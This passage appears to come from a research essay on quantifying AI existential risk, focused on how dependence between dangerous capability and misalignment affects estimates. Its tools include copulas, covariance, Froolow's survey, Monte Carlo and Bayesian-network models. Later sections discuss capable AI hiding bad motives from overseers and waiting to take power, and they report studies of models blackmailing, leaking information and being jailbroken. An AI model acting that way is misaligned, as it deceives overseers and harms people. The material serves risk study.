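Published proposals to use copulas in AI risk modelling are still general. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (December 2025) reviewed the tools used in other safety-critical industries and asked how to adapt them to advanced AI. They complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect the dependence between the probabilities of different events, and list copulas among the possible remedies.

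They say copulas are attractive because a copula models statistical dependence without assuming anything about causes. They suggest using copulas for systemic or cascading risks, such as correlated failures across many AI agents. Another of their examples is that advances in AI capabilities might make cyberattacks more sophisticated while improving cyberdefence. They acknowledge that choosing the right copula can be difficult, but this understates the problem for rare events, where the choice can change the answer sevenfold and data on whether the events happened cannot help make it.

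Touzet and colleagues also illustrate marginal distributions with the probability of a hardware failure and the probability of a software bug. These are yes-or-no events, for which a copula contributes a single number. Perrier (2025), whose *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* they draw on, is more careful here. He uses copulas only for quantities he treats as continuous, such as cost or time to completion. He uses Markov chains, which give the probability of each state given the previous one, for components that move between discrete states such as normal operation, minor failure and critical failure.

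Perrier's worked example is a logistics business that uses AI to forecast demand, pick goods in a warehouse and deliver them. Since there is little data on AI failures, he proposes borrowing "lookalike" distributions from similar processes, such as older warehouse robots, and correcting them as data on the AI system come in. This works for a warehouse because older robots did much the same job and failures are frequent enough to learn from. For capability and misalignment, a forecaster would have to borrow the dependence as well as the marginals, and it is hard to think of a technology whose record could be used to estimate how the two depend on each other at the extremes.

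Research on financial risk raises a more basic objection. *Performing Bayesian Risk Aggregation using Discrete Approximation Algorithms with Graph Factorization* (2015) reports a long-standing argument that treating dependence only as correlation is insufficient, because it ignores what the analyst believes about the causes behind the data. That omission may be tolerable where data are plentiful, but for C and M, beliefs about causes are most of what anyone has. Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which represent such beliefs as a diagram of causes and conditional probabilities, partly because other people can then inspect the assumptions. A forecaster who chooses a Gumbel copula over a Clayton presumably also has some belief about causes, but it can't be recovered from the parameter θ.

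## When the input probabilities are themselves uncertain

A forecaster who is unsure of the value of p or q can spread weight over several values. Dependence can then arise in two ways. Dangerous capability may make misalignment more likely, as before, and a forecaster who has underestimated one probability may also have underestimated the other.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a forecaster is torn between two theories of AI progress and gives each a weight of one half:

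| | Probability of C | Probability of M given C | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Slow progress | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The average probabilities are again 0.65 and 0.40, which multiply to 0.26, but the forecaster's joint probability is 0.30. The chain rule is applied correctly in each row, so the error in 0.26 comes only from averaging the columns before multiplying them.

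### The covariance of two uncertain probabilities

Let P be the uncertain probability of C and Q the uncertain probability of M given C. Writing E for the weighted average over everything the forecaster considers possible,

E[PQ] = E[P]E[Q] + Cov(P, Q)

The last term, the covariance, is the average product of the two probabilities' deviations from their means. In the example, both probabilities are 0.20 above average under fast progress and 0.20 below it under slow progress, so the covariance is 0.04.

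A forecaster could avoid the problem by reporting the correct conditional probability, 0.30/0.65 = 0.46. This is higher than 0.40 because the arrival of dangerous capability is evidence for the fast theory and raises its weight from 0.50 to 0.65. Forecasters who average each step separately miss this update, even if every number they average is properly conditional.

The covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations in either direction:

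−SD(P) × SD(Q) ≤ Cov(P, Q) ≤ SD(P) × SD(Q)

Both standard deviations are 0.20 here, so the joint probability must lie between 0.22 and 0.30. It would be 0.22 if fast progress went with easy alignment. This range is much narrower than the Fréchet–Hoeffding range of 0.05 to 0.40, and Carlsmith's product varies only from 4.3% to 5.9% across it. The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds also hold for the averages E[P] and E[Q], and they are tighter when the forecaster is so unsure that P and Q could each be almost 0 or almost 1.

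Dividing the formula by E[P]E[Q] shows when the covariance matters:

E[PQ] / (E[P]E[Q]) = 1 + correlation × (SD(P)/E[P]) × (SD(Q)/E[Q])

The correction depends on how large the uncertainties are relative to their means. If P averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and Q averages 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a correlation of 0.5 between them doubles the joint probability.

If Q is instead the unconditional probability of M under each theory, the overall covariance between C and M is the average covariance within the theories plus Cov(P, Q). Someone who thinks C and M are independent under both theories in the table therefore still has dependent credences overall, with an odds ratio of about 2.1.

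Longer chains magnify the effect. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) comments on the four survival stories of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. Grossi argues that for someone with no information about the stories, the relationships between them make catastrophe more likely than it first appears. A simple calculation, not Grossi's, shows how this can happen. If each story has an unknown chance of failing, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the four chances are unrelated, the probability that all four fail is about 6%, the same as when each chance is known to be 50%. If all four stories share one unknown chance of failing, the probability rises to 20%, even though the average chance for each story is still 50%.

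### "Dissolving AI Risk"

The best-known attempt to run a model like Carlsmith's with uncertain inputs is *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), an essay by a health economist who posts as Froolow. He entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is invented.

Froolow surveyed 42 readers of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's chain, except that they assumed that AGI would be invented and added a step to exclude catastrophes that someone deliberately orders an AI to cause.

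| Step, given the earlier ones | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| This grows until AGI permanently disempowers humanity | 57.0% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
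| Product | 18.7% |

Respondents also gave a direct estimate of the whole chain, which averaged 23.2%.

Froolow then applied a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no signs of alien civilizations. He generated 5,000 "synthetic" forecasts, each made by randomly picking one respondent's answer separately for each of the six steps and multiplying the six answers. The forecasts had a geometric mean of 1.6% and an arithmetic mean of about 9.6%, and about half of them were below 3%.

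The essay attributes the low results to an asymmetry in multiplication. Four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% give about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% cannot raise it. One low answer is therefore enough to make the forecast low, and six random draws give six chances of getting one. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, balanced by a few worlds where it is very high.

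This mechanism explains why the distribution is lopsided, but it doesn't lower the mean. When a computer draws each factor independently, the covariances are zero, so the mean of the products equals the product of the means. At a commenter's request, Froolow multiplied the simple averages of the six steps and got 9.74%, almost the same as the simulation's 9.65%. The essay's fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from a change of method in its table, which Froolow conceded in the comments was "a tiny bit naughty". He got 18.7% by taking the geometric mean at each step and then multiplying, and 1.6% by multiplying first and then taking the geometric mean.

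The result also depends heavily on a few extreme answers. Removing the top and bottom 10% of answers to each question, which another commenter asked about, raised the geometric mean to about 7%.

### Keeping each person's answers together

Drawing each stage's probability from a different respondent assumes that a respondent's answers are unrelated across stages. A commenter illustrated the problem with two imaginary forecasters, Aida, who gives each of the six stages a probability of 10%, and Bjorn, who gives each 99%. Aida's product is one in a million, and Bjorn's is 94%. Someone who gives each forecaster a 50% chance of being right should estimate 47%. Shuffling their answers mostly produces mixtures that neither would accept, and the arithmetic mean of the resulting products is only 2.6%.

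Another commenter proposed a direct test, which was to multiply each respondent's own six answers and compare the results with the synthetic forecasts. If the answers to different questions were unrelated, the two sets of products would have the same distribution. Froolow ran the test:

| | Simple mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Shuffled answers | 9.6% | 1.6% |

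Shuffling lowered the simple mean by nearly half and the geometric mean by about 30%. Positive correlation between respondents' answers to different questions presumably explains most of the drop, but some respondents skipped questions, so the shuffled and original means would not match exactly even without correlation. If the 17.3% comes from multiplying only the answers people gave, each skipped step counted as certain, and the figure is somewhat too high.

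The essay acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Its example is that AGI might come from emulating human brains, which could make alignment easier. The simulation would then have to draw an answer about alignment that fits the one already drawn about how AGI arrives.

Froolow defended the conclusion on three grounds. First, he knew of no strong theoretical argument that particular steps in Carlsmith's chain are correlated. Second, a four-step chain that merged the steps most likely to overlap gave nearly the same geometric mean. Third, the survey showed more correlations than chance would produce, but most of them involved the alignment question. He also thought an error of about 50% was tolerable when the inputs were uncertain by a factor of ten.

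That is a reasonable defence of the claim that the distribution is lopsided, but a weaker defence of independence, because the survey's low answers cluster. Five people gave exactly one answer below 10%, two gave two, two gave three, and one gave four. If those 19 low answers were scattered at random among 42 people with six answers each, on average fewer than one person would have three or more, but in the survey three people did. Shuffling breaks up these clusters and spreads the low answers over many more of the synthetic forecasts, where each one is enough to make the product low.

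### Arithmetic or geometric mean

In the survey results above, shuffling changes the estimate by a factor of less than two, while the choice of average changes it by a factor of six or more. Much of the comment thread was about which average to use. That dispute is separate from whether to shuffle, because someone can take either kind of mean whether they keep each person's answers together or shuffle them.

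To calculate the geometric mean, Froolow converts each probability to odds, takes the geometric mean of the odds, and converts the result back to a probability. Without any shuffling, Aida and Bjorn's own products have a simple mean of 47% but a geometric mean of 0.4%.

The case for the simple mean is that it follows from the laws of probability when the forecasts describe mutually exclusive possibilities. Suppose a gamble pays $80 for a win and loses $20 otherwise, and the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The overall chance is 25%, so a player gains $5 per round on average. A player who used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 9%, would refuse this profitable bet. One commenter made the same point with the essay's own numbers. In the simulation, worlds where the risk is above 35% have 7.6% of the weight. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7% to the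 total, so the overall probability cannot be 1.6%.

Supporters of the geometric mean treat the respondents as making noisy estimates of the same quantity. A commenter cited two large comparisons in which the geometric mean gave better predictions than the simple mean or the median. The same advice recommends the simple mean for combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions.

Froolow describes his 5,000 products as possible worlds, which should be summarized by their simple mean, but he summarizes them as if they were noisy forecasts. It is also doubtful that the products represent possible worlds. One respondent might answer 50% because they think the outcome is a matter of chance, while another might think alignment is either almost hopeless or almost trivial but not know which. The survey records the same answer for both. Froolow recommends that funders prepare separately for high-risk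 and low-risk worlds, which makes sense only if the second respondent is right.

### The answers of Carlsmith's reviewers

The estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Eleven people, including Carlsmith, gave probabilities for both premise 1 (timelines) and premise 3 (alignment difficulty). The calculations below weight the 11 pairs of answers equally and leave out the incentives premise, as in the running example.

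| | Mean of premise 1 | Mean of premise 3 | Product of the means | Mean of the products | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 0.575 | 0.491 | 0.282 | 0.313 | 0.50 |
| Without Thorstad | 0.557 | 0.540 | 0.301 | 0.344 | 0.84 |

Those who expect advanced AI sooner also tend to think alignment is harder. The main exception is Thorstad, who gave 75% for timelines and 0.1% for alignment difficulty. Leaving out that pair raises the correlation from 0.50 to 0.84. With so few people, a correlation of 0.50 could easily arise by chance, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.85.

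The covariance across all 11 reviewers' estimates is 0.030, half the maximum of 0.061 that the standard deviations allow. It raises the joint probability by 11%, much less than the typical disagreement between two reviewers.

The effect is larger over the whole chain. For the ten people who gave all six probabilities, again including Carlsmith, the product of the means is 5.6% and the mean of the products is 10.6%, because small covariances between many pairs of premises add up. Much the same happened in Froolow's survey, where keeping each respondent's answers together raised the simple mean by a similar factor. But Kokotajlo and Lifland account for about 70% of the sum behind the 10.6%, and replacing either with a more typical reviewer would lower that mean considerably.

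### Why correlated opinions are not correlated events

The 0.50 compares different reviewers' answers, so it does not estimate how strongly capability and misalignment are related. The phi coefficient and the odds ratio measure that relationship across possible futures, using one person's probabilities. Each of the 11 answers for premise 3 is already conditional on advanced AI being feasible, so it includes whatever dependence that reviewer believes in.

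Correlation between reviewers' estimates of the two probabilities doesn't show whether they think the events are dependent. Reviewers who all thought the events were independent would still give strongly correlated estimates if some were more pessimistic than others about everything. And if every reviewer gave the same estimates, 65% and 40%, there would be no correlation to measure, even if they all thought that misalignment was almost impossible without dangerous capability.

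General optimism or pessimism is one likely source of the correlation. Another is a worldview whose beliefs support all of a forecaster's answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, forecasters who were concerned about AI and forecasters who were sceptical mostly had different cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The concerned group's top cruxes tended to be about alignment research, and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. The groups also disagreed less about risk over longer time horizons. A sceptic who expects everything to happen slowly would give low probabilities for any question with a deadline of 2070, including several of Carlsmith's.

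Differences in interpretation can instead make the two answers negatively correlated. Someone who sets a low bar for "advanced AI" will think it likely to arrive soon and may also think such modest systems are easy to align.

Correlated opinions affect the joint probability for a reader who treats the reviewers as rival theories, one of which is right. A reader who gives all 11 equal weight has a probability of 0.575 for C. If C happens, the reader should give more weight to the reviewers who thought it likely. Kokotajlo's weight rises from 9% to 12%, while Wallace's falls to under 2%. The reader's probability for premise 3 is then 0.54, compared with a simple average of 0.49. C and premise 3 are therefore dependent in the reader's own credences, but the dependence comes from the reader's decision about whom to trust. A reader who thinks the reviewers are equally well informed and differ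 only in temperament has no reason to make this adjustment.

### Does shuffling remove bias or information?

One commenter pointed out that the correlation could be something to remove, because it mainly reflects errors in reasoning, or something to keep, because it reflects how the problem is structured.

Suppose the correct probabilities are 0.65 and 0.40, but half of the respondents are gloomy and add 0.10 to both, while the other half subtract 0.10 from both. The products of each respondent's two answers average 0.27, slightly above the correct 0.26. Shuffling the answers among respondents restores 0.26, because it separates errors that came from the same mood. Multiplying the average answers gives the same result without a simulation. Neither method helps if the whole group is too gloomy, because shuffling removes only the covariance between answers and leaves the average answer for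 each probability unchanged.

Shuffling loses information when the answers to later steps depend on what the respondent meant by earlier ones. It could combine Thorstad's 0.1% for alignment difficulty with Kokotajlo's 95% for disempowerment, although the 95% presumably describes the kind of misaligned systems that Kokotajlo expects and Thorstad does not. No respondent made the resulting forecast, so none can be asked to defend it. Shuffling also makes it look as if there is more evidence than there is. Forty-two people answering six questions give at most 252 answers, even though those answers can be recombined in more than five billion ways.

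Moodiness should produce correlations between nearly all the answers, whereas a specific belief about AI should produce them only among the steps it bears on. In Froolow's survey, the correlations were mostly with the alignment question, which fits a specific belief somewhat better. That seems a reason to keep each respondent's answers together, though 42 people are too few to be confident. Reporting the result both ways takes little extra work and shows how much it depends on the assumption.

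### Independent sampling in recent risk models

Monte Carlo models run a calculation thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs and report the spread of the results. The same question arises for these models as for Froolow's survey, and the modeller's answer largely determines how certain the results appear.

A June 2026 risk assessment of loss of control draws all its inputs independently. It lists six threats, such as deceptive alignment and power-seeking, and gives each a starting probability. It multiplies that by the failure probability of each of two or three barriers, then adds up the six results. Every input has a low, a most likely and a high value. Over 1,000 runs, the median probability of losing control by 2070 is 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

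That interval is surprisingly narrow given how widely experts differ on the question. It is narrow mainly because the 23 inputs are sampled independently, so high values for some are usually offset by low values for others and the errors cancel. The assessment, however, presents the narrow interval as evidence that the model is consistent and robust. In its own sensitivity analysis, which avoids this cancellation by moving inputs together, raising only the six starting probabilities from their lowest to their highest values changes the result from 8.2% to 17.9%.

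The published ranges are enough to work out the opposite extreme, in which all 23 inputs rise and fall together. The 90% interval is then about 6% to 23%, roughly five times as wide as under independence. Perfect correlation is unrealistic, but even a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of inputs would widen the interval by more than half. The mean rises by less than one percentage point even with perfect correlation, because each input's range is fairly narrow compared with its average.

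Some correlation between the inputs is very likely. The assessment lists "scalable alignment techniques" as a barrier against three of the six threats and gives it a separate input for each. If those techniques are weak against one threat, they will probably be weak against all three. Many of the other values are inferred from the same few reports, so a mistake in reading those reports would shift several inputs in the same direction.

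The assessment also assumes that the barriers themselves fail independently. If one barrier's failure makes the next more likely to fail, the 12.8% is too low, however well the model represents the uncertainty in its inputs. The assessment acknowledges that it could underestimate correlated failures for this reason.

In SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) pick one expert at random for each run and take all the inputs from that person, because an expert's estimates for different inputs are correlated. This produces a mixture of the experts' separate distributions. In Froolow's survey, the same method would have given a simple mean of 17.3% instead of 9.6%.

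The group intends the method to cover loss of control, but has so far applied it mainly to cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated the inputs for one attack scenario, and language models simulating experts supplied estimates at a larger scale. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Keeping each expert's answers together matters most for such quantities, because the covariance between two inputs can be large only if both vary a lot.

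Sampling by expert does not capture every dependence. A single expert may be unsure how skilled attackers are, and greater skill would raise the chance of success at several steps at once. The methodology accounts for this by adding attacker skill to the model as a shared cause. For simplicity, it leaves out copulas, which could represent dependence when nobody can identify the cause. It also omits the covariance between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although Murray and colleagues point out that more people would probably attempt an attack that was more likely to work. If so, multiplying the average number of attackers by their average success rate underestimates the expected number of successful attacks, for the same reason that 0.65 × 0.40 underestimates the joint probability when fast progress and difficult alignment tend to occur together.

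## Common causes and the sign of the dependence

Capability and misalignment can be dependent even if neither affects the other, because they can share a common cause. Suppose a race between developers makes dangerous capability more likely by the deadline and also leaves less time for alignment research. Learning that dangerous capability had arrived would then be a reason to suspect a race, and therefore to think misalignment more likely.

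The same arithmetic applies when a forecaster is unsure which of two theories of AI progress is right. But a common cause is part of the world, and people can sometimes change it.

### The law of total covariance

Let Z be the common cause. For a given value of Z, write p_Z for the probability of C, q_Z for the probability of M and x_Z for the probability of both. The law of total covariance states that

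x − pq = E[x_Z − p_Z q_Z] + Cov(p_Z, q_Z)

The left side is the overall covariance between C and M. The term E[x_Z − p_Z q_Z] is the average covariance among futures with the same value of Z, and it is zero if Z is the only thing connecting the two events. The term Cov(p_Z, q_Z) is the covariance that the common cause contributes.

If Z has only two values, with probabilities w and 1 − w, that contribution is

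w(1 − w) × (difference in p_Z) × (difference in q_Z)

where both differences compare the same two kinds of world in the same order. A factor that pushes C and M in the same direction makes them positively dependent, and a factor that pushes them in opposite directions makes them negatively dependent. With more than two values, the rule holds if both probabilities always rise together, or if one always falls as the other rises. It can fail if, say, misalignment is most likely at a middling pace of progress.

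Both illustrative cases below keep the marginals at 0.65 and 0.40. Each has two equally likely kinds of world, and C and M are independent within each kind.

| Kind of world | Probability of C | Probability of M | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent developers | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Less competent developers | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Hurried progress | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
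| Unhurried progress | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

In the first case, competence helps developers both reach dangerous capability and align their systems. The covariance is ¼ × 0.50 × (−0.40) = −0.05, so the joint probability is 0.21 and Carlsmith's product falls from 5.1% to about 4.1%. In the second case, haste makes both events more likely. The covariance is +0.05, so the joint probability is 0.31 and the product rises to 6.1%.

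Dangerous capability (C) and misaligned goals (M) are dependent because learning that C has occurred changes the probability of each kind of world. In both cases, it raises the probability of the kind of world where C is likely from 50% to 69%. P(M given C) then falls to 0.32 if that is a world of competent developers, and rises to 0.48 if it is a world of hurried progress.

These are strong common causes, since each more than doubles the probability of C and changes the probability of M by a factor of three, yet the resulting odds ratios are only 0.40 and 2.6. With two equally likely kinds of world, the joint probability would reach its upper bound of 0.40 only if dangerous capability were certain in hurried worlds and misalignment were impossible in the others. A rarer factor contributes less covariance. If hurried worlds made up only 10% of futures, the same differences in probability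 would contribute 0.018 instead of 0.05.

### Arguments for negative dependence

In a forum discussion of Bergal's (2019) summary of an interview with Paul Christiano, a commenter proposed something very like the first case. In the commenter's scenario, building and aligning artificial general intelligence both depend on how competent we are. If we are not competent enough to align it, perhaps we are not competent enough to build it either, "so there is no problem".

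The same commenter also described a model with the opposite result, in which competence includes the ability to coordinate. A competent civilization that cannot align AI will then agree not to build it, so a civilization that fails at alignment is also more likely to fail to refrain from building AI. Competence lowers the probability of both C and M in this model, so the numbers for hurried and unhurried progress apply, with incompetence in place of hurry. Changing only the definition of "competence" raises the joint probability from 0.21 to 0.31.

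People can also be good at building AI but bad at handling it safely. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, is fairly confident that advanced AI will become feasible by 2070, but he expects civilization to respond so incompetently that it would probably fail even if alignment were not especially hard. The argument from incompetence works only if the incompetence extends to engineering, and the companies that build AI are presumably selected for engineering skill.

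The philosopher David Wallace, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, has a more specific reason to expect negative dependence. He suspects that understanding an AI's goals is closely connected with understanding how to build an advanced planning system, and he doubts that developers will teach AI its goals through anything as crude as training data. If he is right, developers who reach dangerous capability will already have learned how to set goals. His low probability for advanced AI by 2070 fits this view, since developers would still lack an essential piece of understanding.

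The best evidence against Wallace's view is that developers have since gained a great deal of capability without the understanding he thought they would need. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, attributes rapid advances in capability to the scaling of large language models and describes the decision logic of such systems as opaque. Wallace could still argue that training systems on data will stop short of dangerous capability, but that gets harder to believe as these systems keep improving.

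Ben Garfinkel, another reviewer, has argued that making AI capable and giving it the right goals are likely to go together. A cleaning robot, for instance, is not much use until it has learned what its owners want cleaned and what they want left alone. A system may also learn the wrong goal because it is too crude to represent the right one, in which case further training could fix the problem. This is a good argument about capabilities that people want to buy, but it is less convincing about a system that represents its developers' wishes well and still pursues something else.

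An anonymous reviewer, a software engineer on an AI research team, suggested that increasing capabilities may require better control over how AI systems make decisions. If so, developers without that control would get stuck before their systems became dangerous. But developers may be able to make a system more capable by controlling what it does, without controlling what it is trying to achieve. The reviewer still thought that alignment would probably be difficult, though they expected warning signs and feedback to prevent great damage.

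### Arguments for positive dependence

The main argument for positive dependence is that more capable systems are harder to supervise and correct. Carlsmith and Garfinkel discussed it in Garfinkel's answers to Open Philanthropy's questions about the 2021 report. A sufficiently capable system could predict which behaviour would make its developers suspicious and avoid it. Carlsmith worries that developers will reward good behaviour that comes from bad motives, such as a plan to behave well now and take power later, and so reinforce those motives. A weak system does not understand its overseers well enough to carry out such a plan.

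M concerns the goals that systems have, whether or not anyone notices them. Concealment therefore raises the probability of M only if developers would otherwise have discovered and corrected misaligned goals.

Carlsmith is also unsure whether a trained aversion to seeking power would survive a large increase in capability. A system that has learned not to murder people might freeze them cryogenically instead, and a more capable system can find more such alternatives. A blanket aversion to anything resembling power-seeking would not work, because developers want systems to do some things that resemble it, such as learning useful information.

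Garfinkel replies with the example of a toy car that can switch its engine on or leave it off. The car needs its engine on for almost any goal about where it goes, so switching it on is a simple form of gaining power. But if people always give the car negative feedback for switching the engine on, it will learn to leave it off. Giving the car thousands of possible speeds makes the engine far more useful without making this harder to learn. By analogy, a system's ability to gain more power need not make restraint harder to teach. Garfinkel concedes that the car cannot plan and that the analogy may not hold for systems that can.

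He also rejects human beings as evidence that capable agents seek power, because violence was often advantageous in human evolution, while AI training would almost never reward anything similar. He recalls that high estimates of past violence imply about one murder for every four people who passed on their genes. Christiano made a related point in the interview that Bergal summarised. He thought people could probably breed friendly, docile animals slightly smarter than humans.

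Garfinkel's reply is strongest against the idea that capable systems will seek power however they are trained. It is weaker against Carlsmith's worry about motives, because developers can penalise every violent act they see and still reward a system that is waiting for a better opportunity. The argument predates today's systems. Christiano said he would look at whether future AI systems become deceptive and how they respond to simple oversight, and measurements on current models can at least begin to address those questions.

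More capable systems are harder to supervise. This is a direct effect of capability on misalignment, so it belongs in the average covariance within each kind of world. A common cause can work in the opposite direction at the same time. Suppose, in the example with competent developers, that dangerous capability raises the chance of misalignment from 10% to 21% where developers are competent and from 45% to 83% where they are not. The marginals are still 0.65 and 0.40, but the joint probability is now 0.26. Capability makes misalignment more likely in both kinds of world, but the two events are independent overall because competent developers are more likely to build dangerous capability and less likely to produce misaligned goals.

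Competition is another source of positive dependence. In Garfinkel's summary of Carlsmith's argument, people may deploy a system they have doubts about when the benefits are large, especially under competition. As more groups make this decision separately, it becomes more likely that at least one badly misjudges the risk. Competition presumably also brings dangerous capability sooner.

Carlsmith's view that the difficulty of alignment is largely uncorrelated with when advanced AI arrives does not rule this out. M depends on both how hard the problem is and whether developers have solved it by the time they build the most advanced systems. A problem that needs ten years of work is equally hard however fast AI arrives, but developers with only five years are less likely to solve it. The best reply is that faster progress also gives people better tools. If alignment research speeds up as much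 as capability research, developers could make the same progress on alignment in fewer years. Aschenbrenner, another reviewer, lists help from AI among the reasons why misaligned systems may be fairly easy to correct, although this bears more on whether misalignment leads to disempowerment than on whether it occurs.

### Recording the structure in a Bayesian network

In a Bayesian network, arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Each node has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes, called its parents. Unlike a copula, the network shows where the dependence comes from.

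Suppose a network contains both competence and hurry. Each is present in half of all futures, independently of the other, and has half the effect that it had in the earlier examples:

| Kind of world | Probability of C | Probability of M | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, hurried | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Competent, unhurried | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Less competent, hurried | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
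| Less competent, unhurried | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The two common causes cancel, so multiplying 0.65 by 0.40 gives the correct joint probability. But that calculation doesn't show how an intervention would change it. If governments could remove the hurry from every future, the joint probability would fall to 0.145 and Carlsmith's full product to 2.9%, with his other four figures unchanged. Making all developers competent would lower the joint probability only to 0.245 and the full product to 4.8%, because competence would also make dangerous capability more likely.

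The nine cyberattack models that SaferAI published in December 2025 are a working example of such networks. Murray and colleagues place an AI system's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, at the root of each network. Arrows run from this score to the steps of the attack and to quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. Each step also depends on the one before it, so experts estimate the chance that attackers succeed at a step, given that they succeeded at the previous one and had help from an AI with a certain score. Multiplying these estimates applies the chain rule.

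The benchmark score is a common cause, since a more capable AI helps with many steps at once. If the modellers enter a range of possible scores, uncertainty about AI capability makes the steps positively dependent. A single known score does not vary, so it adds nothing to the covariance. The published results give the risk at two fixed levels, one for the best systems of late 2025 and one for a system that could solve all the benchmark tasks, and do not include uncertainty about which level AI will reach.

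Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their networks cannot be used to answer arbitrary questions, such as how likely one step is to succeed if another does. The experts estimate each step only for attacks in which the previous step succeeded. A model of C and M built this way would give the joint probability but not P(M given not C), so it could not supply q or the odds ratio.

### What a network leaves to judgement

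Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume that their parameters are independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified". For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping malware avoid detection. But representing dependence properly takes a lot of work, since five parameters have ten pairs that could be related and ten parameters have 45. Explicit dependencies can also add parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of including the dependencies.

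The same problem appears in small networks. A yes-or-no node with k yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ probabilities. The network with competence and hurry therefore needs ten numbers, two for the causes and four each for C and M, whereas the two-by-two table needs three. Adding an arrow from C to M, to represent the difficulty of supervising capable systems, would raise the total to 14. Nobody has data for any of them. Jackson and colleagues note that loss of control has no historical analogues, and that the field has no standard list of steps for it like the one cybersecurity modellers use. The network shows which numbers someone has to guess, but it doesn't make the guesses more accurate.

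Modellers also have to decide which arrows to draw, and even exact values of p, q and x would not determine which network is right. An arrow from C to M can reproduce any two-by-two table, and so can an arrow from M to C or a suitable common cause. The network may also omit causes that nobody thought of. Modellers can add a "leak" term to allow for these, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity in SaferAI's general methodology. A zero leak term is easier to accept for ransomware, where investigators have studied many attacks, than for an event that has never happened.

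Feedback is also hard to model, because the arrows cannot form a loop. A serious accident with a misaligned system might lead governments to slow capability research, which would leave more time for alignment. More capable AI might also speed up alignment research. A modeller can represent such loops by giving each year its own copy of every node, but must then guess many more probabilities.

Jackson and colleagues recommend maintaining several models with different structures and comparing the results. They think agreement about which interventions work best may matter more than agreement about the level of risk. The network with competence and hurry shows that such agreement can be fragile. If competence makes developers better at holding back instead of better at building, its effect on C changes sign. The joint probability then rises only slightly, from 0.26 to 0.285. But making all developers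 competent now lowers it to 0.17, exactly as much as removing the hurry does, whereas in the original network it had almost no effect.

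## Measurements of capability and misalignment across AI systems

Researchers can measure the correlation between capability and misbehaviour only in existing models, and the studies from 2026 find that its sign varies across sets of models, companies and tasks.

### Correlations across models

The broadest comparison, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), covers 40 models. It measured capability with 500 questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge across many academic subjects, and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science knowledge. It measured misalignment with 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral-Large blackmailed someone or leaked information in 85% of its decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%.

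Their misalignment score is the share of decisions in which the model did neither, so a higher score means safer behaviour. A negative correlation with capability therefore means more capable models tended to behave worse, which corresponds to positive dependence between C and M. The correlations compare rankings and can range from −1 to 1.

| Models | Number | Correlation of capability with safe behaviour |
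|---|---|---|
| Original set, from 2024–25 | 21 | −0.45 |
| First new batch | 6 | +0.54 |
| Second new batch | 13 | +0.01 |
| Both new batches | 19 | +0.07 |
| All models | 40 | −0.16 |

Among the original 21 models, more capable models tended to behave worse, but the 19 new ones show almost no relationship between capability and behavior. The samples are too small to establish that the relationship differs between the two sets. The 95% interval for the correlation is −0.85 to +0.09 for the original models and −0.54 to +0.22 for all 40. Both intervals include zero, as does the interval for the difference between the two correlations. The figure for all 40 is also not an independent test, because it includes the 21 models that prompted the follow-up.

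The sign also varies within companies. The last column below shows scores from a different safety test, in which the researchers tried to trick models into answering harmful requests (a "jailbreak"). Higher scores again mean safer behaviour.

| Company | Models | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks | Capability and resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
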